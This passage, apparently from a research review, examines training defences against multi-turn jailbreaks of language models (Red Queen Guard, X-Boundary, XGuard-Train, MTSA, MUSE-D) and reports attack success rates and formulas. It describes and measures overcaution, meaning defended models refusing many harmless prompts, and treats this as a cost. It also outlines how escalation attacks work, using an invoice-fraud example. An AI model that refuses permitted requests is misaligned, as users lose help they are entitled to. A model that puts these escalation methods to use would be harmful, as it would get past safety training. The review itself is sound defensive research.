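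A model could therefore reach an ASR near zero by learning to refuse whenever it recognises one of these stories. It might instead have learned something more general, such as that a protective reason does not justify writing out a criminal's plan. The test cannot show which of these the model learned. Researchers could find out by training on five of the ten roles and testing on the other five, or by rewording the test dialogues.

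Jiang and colleagues also tested the defended models against only one multi-turn attack, which they replayed. They did not test an adaptive version, like the one in the *AVISE* retest.

### An August 2026 retest on seven other attacks

In August 2026, *TRACE*, a paper proposing a competing defence, filled some of these gaps (an October 2026 method with the same name is a different one). Miah, Anika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 11,200 published pairs, with the same LoRA rank, learning rate and number of epochs. They then ran seven other multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful requests. In most of the attacks, another language model adapted its messages to the target's replies. Each attack could make several attempts at a request, and it counted as successful if any attempt worked.

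| Attack | General approach | ASR, undefended | ASR, Red Queen Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | questions about related people and things | 45.0% | 9.2% |
| Crescendo | step-by-step escalation | 74.2% | 20.8% |
| AMA | analogies, then a switch to the real subject | 48.3% | 28.3% |
| X-Teaming | planned personas and strategies | 90.8% | 30.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | a search through chains of questions | 98.3% | 45.8% |
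| FITD | small requests that lead to larger ones | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| ICON | forged documents that lend authority | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Average | | 74.9% | 37.5% |

The training taught the model more than how to recognise 40 stories. None of these attacks uses the Red Queen scripts, yet the average ASR halved, and Crescendo succeeded on 21% of the requests instead of 74%. The new average of 37.5% is still far above the 1.2% on the Red Queen test, though the two figures are not directly comparable because that test allowed one scripted attempt and used a different judge. Even so, a developer could not treat the original result as a measure of protection against multi-turn attacks in general.

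ICON was hardly affected. Its drop of 6.7 points amounts to eight requests out of 120, which could easily be chance. *TRACE* also measures the attacker's effort per success in turns, attempts or revisions, depending on the attack. Compared with the undefended model, Red Queen Guard multiplied that effort by 5.2 for ActorAttack and by only 1.1 for ICON. *TRACE* argues that defences of this kind mostly match new conversations against the attacks in their training data. The ICON result fits that argument, while the large drops for Crescendo and ActorAttack suggest that the match can be quite loose.

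Red Queen Guard also made the model less helpful on harmless prompts. The undefended model fully answered 93.2% of PHTest prompts, and the version with Red Queen Guard fully answered 71.1%. In a set of 2,077 prompts, that is about 460 more refusals or partial answers. On the easier XSTest, full answers fell from 92.8% to 86.4%. Lu and colleagues had already found in February 2025 that DPO training on attack dialogues could raise over-refusal while benchmark scores held steady.

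This over-refusal is expected from a training set in which the right answer is always a refusal. X-Guard, another defence in the *TRACE* comparison, trains on 20,000 attack dialogues and 10,000 ordinary instructions. It let through more attacks than Red Queen Guard, with an average ASR of 44.4%, but still fully answered 83.3% of the PHTest prompts. The ordinary instructions may have helped, but X-Guard also uses a different training method, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect.

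The retest also has weaknesses. The researchers had an interest in showing that older defences fall short, and they built their own copy of Red Queen Guard. They did not run it on the Red Queen dialogues, so they could not confirm the original 1.2% figure or check that their copy worked as intended. They also tested only an 8B model, and the larger models might have lost less of their willingness to answer.

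### Honest users with the same story

Neither PHTest nor XSTest includes conversations with honest people in the situations the Red Queen stories describe. A real teacher who finds a worrying note in a classroom would start a conversation much as the Red Queen teacher does, and might ask whether to take the note, whom to tell and what to keep as evidence. A model should answer these questions and refuse only if the teacher then asks for a complete plan of the crime.

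DPO on these dialogues does not directly discourage the earlier, helpful answers, because they are part of the conversation x and the loss compares only two versions of the final answer. But the training data contains thousands of dialogues in which the user is a worried teacher, parent or neighbour, and the preferred final answer in each is a refusal. The model may have learned to refuse requests for a plan, or to refuse anyone who reports a suspicion.

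Jiang and colleagues' test could not detect the second outcome, because every dialogue in it was an attack. A model that refused every worried teacher at the end of the conversation would have scored a perfect 0%. They could have checked by stopping each dialogue after the user's first message and counting how often the trained model still gave advice. They could also have replaced the final request with one an honest person might make, such as how to describe the note to the police. Neither their paper nor *TRACE* reports such a test.

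## February 2025: benchmark scores hold while refusals of harmless questions rise

Five months after the Red Queen paper, Lu and colleagues tested directly whether defences against multi-turn attacks make models refuse harmless questions. They applied four existing defences to each of three open models: Llama-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They then measured each resulting model's ASR under three multi-turn attacks, its refusal rate on four sets of harmless prompts, and its scores on three ability tests.

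Every defence raised the refusal rate on every set of harmless questions for every model, in all 48 comparisons. MMLU scores moved by at most 1.2 points. Lu and colleagues then built their own defence, X-Boundary, which avoids many but not all of the extra refusals.

### The four defences

The training data came mainly from SafeMTData, a collection of 1,680 attack dialogues that end in refusals. Some of the defences also need harmful answers to train against, so Lu and colleagues sent the same user messages to a DeepSeek chatbot and kept the answers that a classifier labelled harmful.

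Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on an attack dialogue followed by a refusal, making each word of that refusal more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Red Queen Guard uses, also uses the harmful answer and raises the probability of the refusal relative to it.

Gradient ascent makes the model less likely to write the harmful answers. It reverses the weight adjustments that training normally uses to make an example more probable. Lu and colleagues used a version described in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Its main term is the DPO loss without the preferred answer, and this term changes the weights less once a harmful answer has become improbable. Two other terms teach refusals and preserve ordinary answers.

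Circuit breaking trains a model to change the activations that lead to harmful answers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used one set of harmful answers and another of texts that the model should handle as before. Their training pushes the activations for the harmful answers away from their original direction and holds the others in place. If the model later starts a harmful answer, the changed activations prevent it from continuing properly, and the text often turns into gibberish. Llama-3 refuses most harmful requests, so with the requests included it would seldom have produced the activations that the training needed to change. The researchers therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone.

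The researchers argued for the method on the grounds that harmful answers resemble one another even though attacks vary endlessly. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking cut the average ASR on single-message tests from 38.1% to 3.8%, and ability scores fell by less than 1%. The researchers also checked for over-refusal on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. They could not use XSTest as an independent check because they had included it in the training texts on which the model's behaviour was meant to stay the same.

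Lu and colleagues extended this training set with the harmful answers from the DeepSeek chatbot, each paired with a single-message version of the request. They therefore trained their circuit-breaking models on the answers that multi-turn attacks produce, but not on the conversations that led to them.

### DPO on Llama-3-8B

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B in per cent. The attack columns show ASR, the next four columns show refusals of harmless prompts, and the last three show ability scores.

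| Defence | ActorAttack | Red Queen | Crescendo | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 68.30 | 79.08 | 59.18 |
| SFT | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 | 68.17 | 76.19 | 54.27 |
| DPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 41.0 | 68.01 | 75.59 | 58.54 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 35.3 | 68.25 | 77.86 | 62.20 |
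| Circuit breaking | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 67.66 | 78.47 | 59.76 |

DPO cut the attack success rate on Red Queen dialogues from 25.0% to 5.0%. Lu and colleagues built their preference pairs with the method Jiang and colleagues used for Red Queen Guard, but they used SafeMTData dialogues, whose user messages come from ActorAttack. The Red Queen stories were therefore new to the model, so the drop is better evidence that the training generalises than Red Queen Guard's result on the stories it was trained on.

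The DPO model scored 68.01 on MMLU, only slightly below the undefended model's 68.30, but it refused more harmless prompts. Refusals rose from 6.8% to 20.0% on XSTest (from 17 to 50 of 250 prompts) and from 13.7% to 41.0% on PHTest. The percentages for PHTest and OR-Bench are consistent with samples of 300 prompts each. If those sample sizes are right, the undefended model refused 109 of the 1,150 harmless prompts in the four sets, and the DPO model refused 310.

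PHTest includes prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", which An and colleagues give as an example of a harmless question that models refuse. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they excluded PHTest's controversial prompts, so some of the 41% may be defensible refusals. Refusals also nearly tripled on XSTest, which has no controversial category.

The attack figures are less precise than the refusal figures. Every ASR for Crescendo is an even percentage, which suggests only 50 test cases. If so, the gap between 8% for SFT and 14% for DPO is three conversations, which is weak evidence about which defence is better. The ASRs for ActorAttack and Red Queen are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 cases each, although Lu and colleagues describe sets of 600.

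They also overstate one result, writing that refusals on PHTest exceeded 40% with every method on Llama-3-8B, when gradient ascent reached only 35.3%. Gradient ascent also gave the weakest protection against ActorAttack, with by far the highest remaining ASR.

### Where ability did fall

Mathematics and coding scores fell more than knowledge scores, mostly under SFT. GSM8K scores fell by 2.9 points on Llama, 4.3 on Qwen and 3.8 on Mistral. HumanEval scores fell by 4.9, 4.3 and 7.3 points respectively, and Mistral's drop was about a fifth of its original score.

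HumanEval has 164 tasks, so each is worth 0.6 points. Gradient ascent raised Llama's score by five tasks. Unlearning harmful answers should not improve programming ability, so changes of that size are probably noise. After SFT, the three models solved eight, seven and twelve fewer tasks. These losses are harder to attribute to chance because they occurred in all three models and alongside losses in mathematics.

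The training settings may explain some of this. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate fifty times as high for SFT as for DPO, so each SFT update could change the model much more. A lower SFT rate might have preserved more of the model's ability, perhaps with weaker protection.

DPO also lowered some scores. Llama's GSM8K score fell by 3.5 points, or about 46 of the test's 1,319 problems. Mistral's fell by 2.1 points and Qwen's rose by 0.3. Circuit breaking hardly affected mathematics or coding scores for any of the three models.

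These losses do not track refusals. The clearest case is gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on XSTest | 6.0% | 58.4% |
| Refusals on OKTest | 19.3% | 70.0% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench | 1.7% | 67.7% |
| Refusals on PHTest | 5.6% | 85.3% |
| MMLU | 74.26 | 74.58 |
| GSM8K | 80.67 | 80.43 |

This model refused most of the harmless prompts in all four sets, yet it had the highest MMLU score of any Qwen2.5-7B version in the comparison. The model could have refused on GSM8K, where it has to write out its answers, but its results there did not show the problem either.

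The same pattern appears in Zhang and colleagues' single-message experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, their unlearning method lowered the MMLU score from 67.8 to 67.4 and raised refusals on XSTest from 4.0% to 29.6%. Scores on MT-Bench, where the model writes free-form answers to everyday questions, also stayed flat.

Their experiments also show that DPO's results depend heavily on β, which controls how far the model moves from its starting point. With a large β, hand-written jailbreaks still succeeded 22.2% of the time and the model refused 8.8% of XSTest prompts. With a small β, the jailbreaks succeeded 0.2% of the time and the model refused 35.6% of the XSTest prompts. MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points of the original in both cases. Lu and colleagues do not report their β, and their DPO results cover only one of many possible settings.

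For SFT and DPO, Lu and colleagues used two ordinary instruction examples for each attack dialogue, taking the ordinary examples from sources such as UltraChat, a general chat dataset. Refusals of harmless questions still rose, because general chat seldom touches on drugs, weapons or abuse, so the model trains on few answers to harmless questions about them.

### Why harmless questions suffer

Lu and colleagues trace the problem to the model's internal representations. A representation is the list of activations that a text produces at one layer of the model. Researchers can treat it as a point or a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the representations of texts that the model handles similarly tend to lie close together.

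Some harmless questions, such as how methamphetamine harms the body, share a subject with harmful requests, such as how to make the drug. The researchers call these questions boundary-safe. According to the researchers, the model's representations of them lie near those of harmful texts. A defence that moves the harmful representations elsewhere has no precise rule for where to stop, so it moves the boundary-safe ones as well, and the model refuses the harmless questions too.

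To illustrate this, they took representations from the tenth layer of Llama-3-8B and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together. After each of the four defences, some points for boundary-safe prompts lay among those for harmful ones. t-SNE distorts distances, so the plots can suggest an overlap but not measure it. The researchers also do not show that the prompts closest to the harmful cluster are the ones the model refuses.

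*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) also links over-refusal to prompts near the model's safety boundary, and uses directions in the representation space to find them. The best support for the diagnosis comes from training the model to separate the two groups, which should reduce refusals if the overlap causes them.

### The erase, retain and separate losses

X-Boundary starts from circuit breaking and adds a loss for that separation. Two of its three losses use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

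The losses are:

L_erase = average over D_e of max( 0, cos( R(x_h), R₀(x_h) ) )

L_retain = average over D_r of ‖ R(x) − R₀(x) ‖

L_separate = average over D_s of max( 0, cos( R(x_r), R₀(x_b) ) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- R(x) is the representation of text x in the model under training, and R₀(x) is its representation in a frozen copy of the original model.
- x_h is a harmful request with a harmful answer.
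- x_r is a harmful request with a refusal.
- x_b is a boundary-safe question with a helpful answer.
- D_e, the erase set, contains the harmful pairs x_h.
- D_r, the retain set, contains ordinary chat, the boundary-safe pairs x_b and the refusals x_r, and x in the retain loss stands for any of these.
- D_s, the separate set, matches each x_b with an x_r.
- ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points.

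The erase loss comes from circuit breaking. Suppose representations had only two numbers, and the original model represented a harmful text as (3, 4). If the trained model represents it as (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If it produces (4, −3), the two directions are at right angles and the loss is 0. The max(0, …) treats every negative cosine as 0, so turning further doesn't lower the loss, and the model only has to stop representing the text in the old way.

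The retain loss keeps all other representations close to where they were. If the representation of a harmless text moved from (3, 4) to (4, 3), a distance of √2, or about 1.41, training would pull it back. Refusals are included so that the model keeps its ability to refuse. The researchers expect erasing and retaining together to move most harmful representations near those of refusals.

That expectation explains why the separate loss, which is meant to move harmful texts away from boundary-safe ones, uses refusals in its formula instead of harmful answers. If harmful texts end up beside the refusals, then turning the refusals to a right angle from the boundary-safe texts should separate the harmful texts from them too. The formula takes the boundary-safe representation from the frozen model, so this loss moves only the refusals. The retain loss pulls the refusals back towards their original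 position, and their final position is a compromise between the two losses.

The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = c_e L_erase + c_r L_retain + c_s L_separate

The loss weights change during training. On Llama-3-8B, the erase and separate losses start with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with 0. By the last of the 180 steps, the erase and separate weights have fallen to 4 and the retain weight has risen to 6. The early steps therefore mainly break up the harmful representations, and later steps put more weight on preserving the rest.

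To obtain boundary-safe examples, Lu and colleagues sampled 500 prompts from OR-Bench, removed any overlap with its test prompts, and had GPT-4o write helpful answers. After trying different amounts on a validation set, they used 500 examples for Llama-3-8B and 50 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

### How X-Boundary compares with circuit breaking

The table compares the undefended models with both methods, again in per cent.

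| Model | Defence | ActorAttack ASR | Red Queen ASR | Crescendo ASR | XSTest refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| | circuit breaking | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 23.6 | 52.0 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| | circuit breaking | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 20.6 | 43.7 |
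| | X-Boundary | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 70.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| | circuit breaking | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 71.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| | circuit breaking | 23.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 43.6 | 64.3 |
| | X-Boundary | 25.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

X-Boundary removed most of the extra refusals that circuit breaking caused. Qwen2.5-14B refused 8.3% of PHTest prompts with X-Boundary, compared with 64.3% with circuit breaking. Ability scores fell by at most 0.6 points on any test. One question that the older defences refused and X-Boundary answered was whether a programme exists to teach children about the dangers of molestation.

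The improvement came with slightly weaker protection. X-Boundary's ASR is higher than circuit breaking's in ten of the twelve comparisons, usually by one or two points, and equal in the other two. None of these gaps would mean much alone, but their consistency suggests a real difference.

X-Boundary at least doubled refusals of PHTest's harmless prompts on all four models compared with no defence. Llama-3-8B refused 86 of 300 prompts (28.7%), up from 41. Its refusals on OR-Bench stayed at 8.0%, but X-Boundary's harmless training examples came from OR-Bench. PHTest's prompts were produced by a different method, so its result is probably a better guide to how models will treat harmless questions that a developer did not anticipate.

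X-Boundary's advantage over circuit breaking was largest on two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. On a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, circuit breaking cut the ActorAttack ASR only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary cut it to 34.0%. The model's dangerous reasoning turned into gibberish, and the researchers wrote rules to detect this, stop the model and substitute a refusal. Scores on three harder tests of mathematics, science and coding barely changed.

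However, the refusal figures for these reasoning models need checking. Lu and colleagues give the same four X-Boundary percentages (2.40, 3.00, 7.33 and 12.00) for the Llama-based model and a Qwen-based one. Two different models are very unlikely to match on all four sets by chance, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake.

Lu and colleagues did not test X-Boundary against human attackers. In Li and colleagues' earlier study, human attackers got past circuit breaking on about half of the tasks.

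### Adding harmless examples without the separate loss

A simpler remedy would be to add boundary-safe examples to the retain set and leave out the separate loss. Lu and colleagues tested this by building up the training in stages. The effect on safety was largest for Mistral-7B:

| Training on Mistral-7B | ActorAttack ASR | Red Queen ASR | Crescendo ASR | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
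|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Harmful answers from single-turn data | 46.0 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 28.8 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Plus answers from multi-turn attacks | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Plus harmless examples | 13.5 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 35.6 | 12.7 | 38.7 |
| Plus separate loss (X-Boundary) | 16.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 10.3 | 26.3 |

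Adding answers from multi-turn attacks gave most of the protection against ActorAttack, but it also caused much of the over-refusal, raising refusals on OR-Bench from 18.0% to 55.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same step cut ActorAttack's success rate from 63.0% to 15.5% and raised OR-Bench refusals from 6.7% to 34.0%.

Adding the harmless examples then reduced OR-Bench refusals to 12.7%, but the Red Queen ASR rose from 11.5% to 30.0%, slightly above its level before the multi-turn answers were added. This is plausibly because Red Queen requests resemble the harmless examples. Like many boundary-safe questions, they mention crime and give a respectable reason for asking, so a model that learns to answer when the reason is sincere may also start answering when it is false. The ActorAttack ASR fell slightly in the same step, so the harmless examples did not weaken the defence against every attack.

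With the separate loss, the Red Queen ASR returned to 13.5% and refusals fell further on every harmless set. This supports the researchers' diagnosis better than the plots do, because the loss acts directly on the overlap they blame. Their measurements of the angles between representations also show that adding harmless examples kept the boundary-safe representations closer to their original directions. The separate loss kept them closer still and increased their angle from the refusals.

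The trade-off was much smaller on the other two models. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmless examples alone raised the Red Queen ASR from 5.5% to 7.0% and the Crescendo ASR from 12% to 16%. On Llama-3-8B, they cut PHTest refusals from 52.0% to 35.3% without raising any of the three ASRs.

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of harmless examples. As it grew, generally refusals fell and attacks succeeded more often. Without the separate loss, 500 examples left the ASR almost as high as with no defence. The Llama results show that this does not happen on every model, but developers have to find the limit by testing. The Mistral results for ActorAttack and Red Queen suggest that a number that suits one attack may be too large for another.

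Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. *MultiBreak* found that X-Boundary cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. The October 2026 paper *TRACE* retrained X-Boundary on 400 single-turn examples and found that it gave the same model almost no protection against multi-turn attacks.

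## 2025 to spring 2026: training on more varied attack dialogues

A model trained on one kind of concealed dialogue may not resist another. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama-3-8B with a version they had fine-tuned on SafeMTData, the attack dialogues that Lu and colleagues also used. ActorAttack, the method used to create those dialogues, succeeded on 79.0% of requests with the original model and 21.4% with the fine-tuned one. Crescendo's success rate fell from 60.0% to 12.0%, even though SafeMTData contains no Crescendo dialogues. But the success rate of the researchers' own attack, X-Teaming, rose from 85.5% to 91.8%.

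In X-Teaming, one language model plans several approaches to each request, with different personas and pretexts. Another holds the conversation, a judge scores every reply, and a fourth component rewrites messages that lower the score. This persistence may explain why X-Teaming usually succeeds more often than ActorAttack, but not why the trained model did no better than the original against X-Teaming. The six-point gap between the two models is only about ten requests out of 159, so the training probably did not weaken the model, but it gave no visible protection either.

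Some researchers responded by building larger and more varied training sets. Others changed how training treats the turns that come before the harmful answer.

### Building SafeMTData and XGuard-Train

In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) built SafeMTData from 600 harmful instructions in the circuit-breaking training data, after filtering out overlaps with the HarmBench test. They used ActorAttack to turn these into 1,680 dialogues. A judge model found the first harmful reply in each dialogue, and the researchers inserted a refusal at that point.

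Supervised fine-tuning on this data cut ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 78.0% to 32.0%. With circuit breaking, the success rate was 16.5% using the multi-turn data and 28.0% using single-turn data. Ren and colleagues also found a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Their training set includes two ordinary chat examples for every attack dialogue, so that the model does not train only on refusals.

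Rahman and colleagues built XGuard-Train from 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories, sampled from WildJailbreak, a public collection. X-Teaming made two to five attack plans for each request and ran them against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. When an attack worked, a language model replaced the harmful reply with a refusal that fit the conversation and explained why the last question was unsafe. XGuard-Train has 30,695 dialogues, about 18 times as many as SafeMTData, and dialogues in both sets average about five turns. X-Teaming's plans averaged 0.702 on a diversity score where higher means more varied, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack's.

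The researchers trained on 14,000 of these dialogues and Tulu-Mix, a set of ordinary instruction data. They give the ratio as 1:2, and their wording suggests one ordinary example for every two attack dialogues, the reverse of Ren and colleagues' recipe. The August 2026 retest of this defence also used twice as many attack dialogues as ordinary instructions. This mix gives the model relatively few examples of answering without refusing.

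### The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B

Rahman and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu-Mix alone and two on Tulu-Mix with attack dialogues added. The table gives the results in per cent. WildGuard is a set of single-message harmful prompts, some blunt and some disguised.

| Training data | X-Teaming ASR | ActorAttack ASR | WildGuard ASR, disguised | WildGuard ASR, blunt | MMLU | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval |
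|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 80.5 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 6.7 | 65 | 59 | 24 | 40 |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1 | 8.9 | 27.3 | 7.3 | 65 | 57 | 26 | 40 |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 18.9 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 65 | 59 | 28 | 36 |

Each set of attack dialogues worked best against the attack that produced it. X-Teaming generated XGuard-Train, so the 22.6% comes from a test with new requests but a familiar style of attack. Testing each set against the other's attack is a fairer comparison. XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's success rate by 57%, and SafeMTData cut X-Teaming's by 39%. XGuard-Train's protection transferred better, but its model also trained on more than eight times as many attack dialogues. The researchers did not test a 1,680-dialogue sample of XGuard-Train, which would have helped separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

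The protection also depended on the attacker's effort. The paper's results table lists a stronger version of X-Teaming, with 50 plans per request instead of ten and up to ten turns instead of seven. Against that version, the ASR was 93.7% after training on SafeMTData and 52.2% after training on XGuard-Train.

Results on Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern. The X-Teaming ASR was 79.2% with ordinary data, 77.4% with SafeMTData and 40.9% with XGuard-Train. But the GSM8K score fell from 70% to 33% with SafeMTData and to 63% with XGuard-Train. The researchers do not explain the drop to 33%. It is far larger than any drop Lu and colleagues saw when they trained on SafeMTData, so it may come from the training set-up or the scoring.

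With XGuard-Train, single-message safety changed little on the WildGuard test. On the Jailbreak Trigger test, the share of harmful answers rose from 10% to 18% for Llama and fell from 8.75% to 5.5% for Qwen. Multi-turn training evidently does not guarantee better behaviour on single messages.

Over-refusal is harder to assess because Rahman and colleagues reported a single XSTest error rate that combines refusals of safe prompts with answers to unsafe ones. On Llama, that rate rose from 24.0% to 28.0% with XGuard-Train and to 28.7% with SafeMTData. The August 2026 retest gives better evidence. The share of PHTest prompts that the model fully answered was about ten percentage points lower with XGuard-Train than with no defence.

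### Which replies should training change?

Even with a larger training set, developers must decide which replies in a dialogue the model should learn to change. Suppose a user claims to be preparing a staff course on invoice fraud, and the model helps with every request. The user asks how companies approve invoices, then which checks small firms tend to skip, then what kind of false invoice gets past those checks. In the fourth turn they ask for a sample email from a supplier, and in the fifth they ask the model to adapt it to a particular company and its accounts clerk.

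Only the last reply is plainly harmful. If a developer trains the model to refuse only there, the user can stop after the fourth turn with most of what they need. Penalising all five replies also teaches the model not to explain how companies approve invoices, which any new bookkeeper might ask about. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to a result that appears only at the end.

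### MTSA: scoring a reply by how the conversation ends

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, approach the problem by letting conversations continue. They train an attacker model and a defended model against each other for three rounds. Each round uses 600 harmful aims, pursued over up to five turns, and 1,000 harmless prompts. The defended model learns as follows:

1. The researchers take one of its replies and obtain an alternative reply to the same message. In the first round they choose harmful replies and rewrite them with a safety instruction. In later rounds the model answers the message several times.
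2. The two models continue the conversation separately from each reply until it ends.
3. A reward model scores both endings for safety and helpfulness.
4. Training changes the relative probability of the two replies to match the difference between those scores.

The loss for one pair of replies is:

L = ( (1/η) × [ log( π(r′|s) / π₀(r′|s) ) − log( π(r|s) / π₀(r|s) ) ] − [ R(e′) − R(e) ] )²

In this formula, s is the conversation so far, r is the original reply, r′ is the alternative, and e and e′ are the endings that r and r′ led to. R is the reward model's score. As in the DPO loss, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy, here taken from the start of the round. The number η sets how far a given difference in reward should move the probabilities.

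This example uses the third turn of the invoice dialogue, with invented scores and η equal to 1. The original reply describes invoices that go undetected, and its conversation ends in a finished fraud email, which scores 0.2. The alternative explains which checks a firm should add, and its conversation ends in a refusal with useful advice, which scores 0.9. The difference is 0.7. Before training, the bracket with the logarithms is 0, so the loss is 0.7², or 0.49. The loss reaches zero when that bracket equals 0.7, at which point the probability of the alternative relative to the original reply has about doubled (e^0.7 ≈ 2.01).

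Standard DPO uses only which reply is better, while this loss also uses how much better the resulting conversation ended. If two replies to the opening question lead to equally good endings, the target difference is zero, and training gives the model no incentive to favour the more cautious reply. This should keep the model from becoming overcautious about harmless opening questions.

One weakness is that a single continuation is a noisy measure of whether a reply leads to harm, because an attacker can fail by chance. Researchers often train a separate model to predict future reward instead, but Guo and colleagues consider such predictions unreliable over several turns. Another weakness is that the first round starts from replies that are already harmful, so it may miss a harmless-looking reply that makes a later harmful one possible.

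The table shows results for two models from 2023, before and after three rounds. BeaverTails tests mostly single messages, and CoSafe tests short dialogues. Lower figures are better on both of these tests and on XSTest.

| Model | Version | ASR, MTSA's attacker | BeaverTails | CoSafe | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 74.5% | 24.5% | 41.2% | 6.76 | 78.4 | 0.283 |
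| Zephyr-7B | MTSA | 23.5% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 6.78 | 77.5 | 0.231 |
| Llama-2-7B | original | 50.5% | 21.5% | 39.4% | 5.64 | 71.4 | 0.340 |
| Llama-2-7B | MTSA | 24.0% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 5.57 | 70.2 | 0.252 |

The first ASR column again uses the attacker from training. On Zephyr, the ASR also fell from 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for Red Queen. The training overlapped somewhat with these attacks, because Guo and colleagues had taught their attacker role play, which Red Queen relies on, but it did not include Red Queen's scripts. General ability hardly changed.

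It is unclear whether over-refusal rose. The XSTest figures in the table improved on both models, but the text of the paper reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal, so the two cannot describe the same rate. The table's figure may combine refusals of safe prompts with answers to unsafe ones, in which case a model could refuse more safe prompts and still get a better total. The paper gives no definition that would settle this.

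Because it continues the conversations, MTSA also used about 20% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in total than training only on the last turn did. The paper gives the increase as 17% because it divides by the new total instead of the old one.

### MUSE-D: finding risky turns by tree search

Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, use Monte Carlo tree search to look for the turns that make a later attack likely to succeed. Each point in the tree is a conversation so far, and each branch is a possible next move by an attacker. The program plays out many conversations, favouring branches that have worked while still trying those it has explored less. After every turn, it checks whether the model would answer the original harmful question. If the model gives a harmful answer, the program credits one success to every turn on the path that led to it.

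For each turn, N is the number of simulated conversations that passed through it and Q is the number of those that ended in a harmful answer. If 20 conversations passed through the third turn of the invoice dialogue and 13 ended in a harmful answer, Q/N would be 0.65. A turn is high-risk if its Q/N is above a chosen threshold, even if the reply there looked harmless. The model rewrites its reply to be safer, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite. The harmful endings go into the training set in the same way. MUSE-D uses the ordinary DPO loss and differs in its choice of examples.

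Yan and colleagues report a threshold of 5, which cannot be right, because Q can never exceed N. They may have copied the judge's cut-off, which is 5 on a ten-point scale. The error matters for reproducing the method, because the threshold determines how many harmless-looking turns the model learns to treat as dangerous.

Q/N also measures something slightly different from a turn's contribution. An opening question can have a high ratio because the attacker's later turns were effective, even if any other opening would have worked just as well.

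The researchers searched for attacks on Llama-3-8B and used the resulting data to train all three models below. The plain DPO version is their baseline.

| Model | Training | ActorAttack ASR | MUSE attack ASR | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 14.0% | 36.0% | 67.9 | 78.1 | 7.14 |
| | DPO | 4.0% | 3.5% | 67.8 | 77.5 | 6.96 |
| | MUSE-D | 1.0% | 1.5% | 67.9 | 78.4 | 6.71 |
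| Llama-3-70B | none | 13.0% | 44.5% | 81.4 | 92.2 | 7.98 |
| | DPO | 4.5% | 7.0% | 81.5 | 92.1 | 7.98 |
| | MUSE-D | 4.0% | 5.5% | 81.4 | 92.5 | 7.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 57.0% | 78.5% | 75.4 | 91.6 | 7.96 |
| | DPO | 38.5% | 54.5% | 75.4 | 89.6 | 7.99 |
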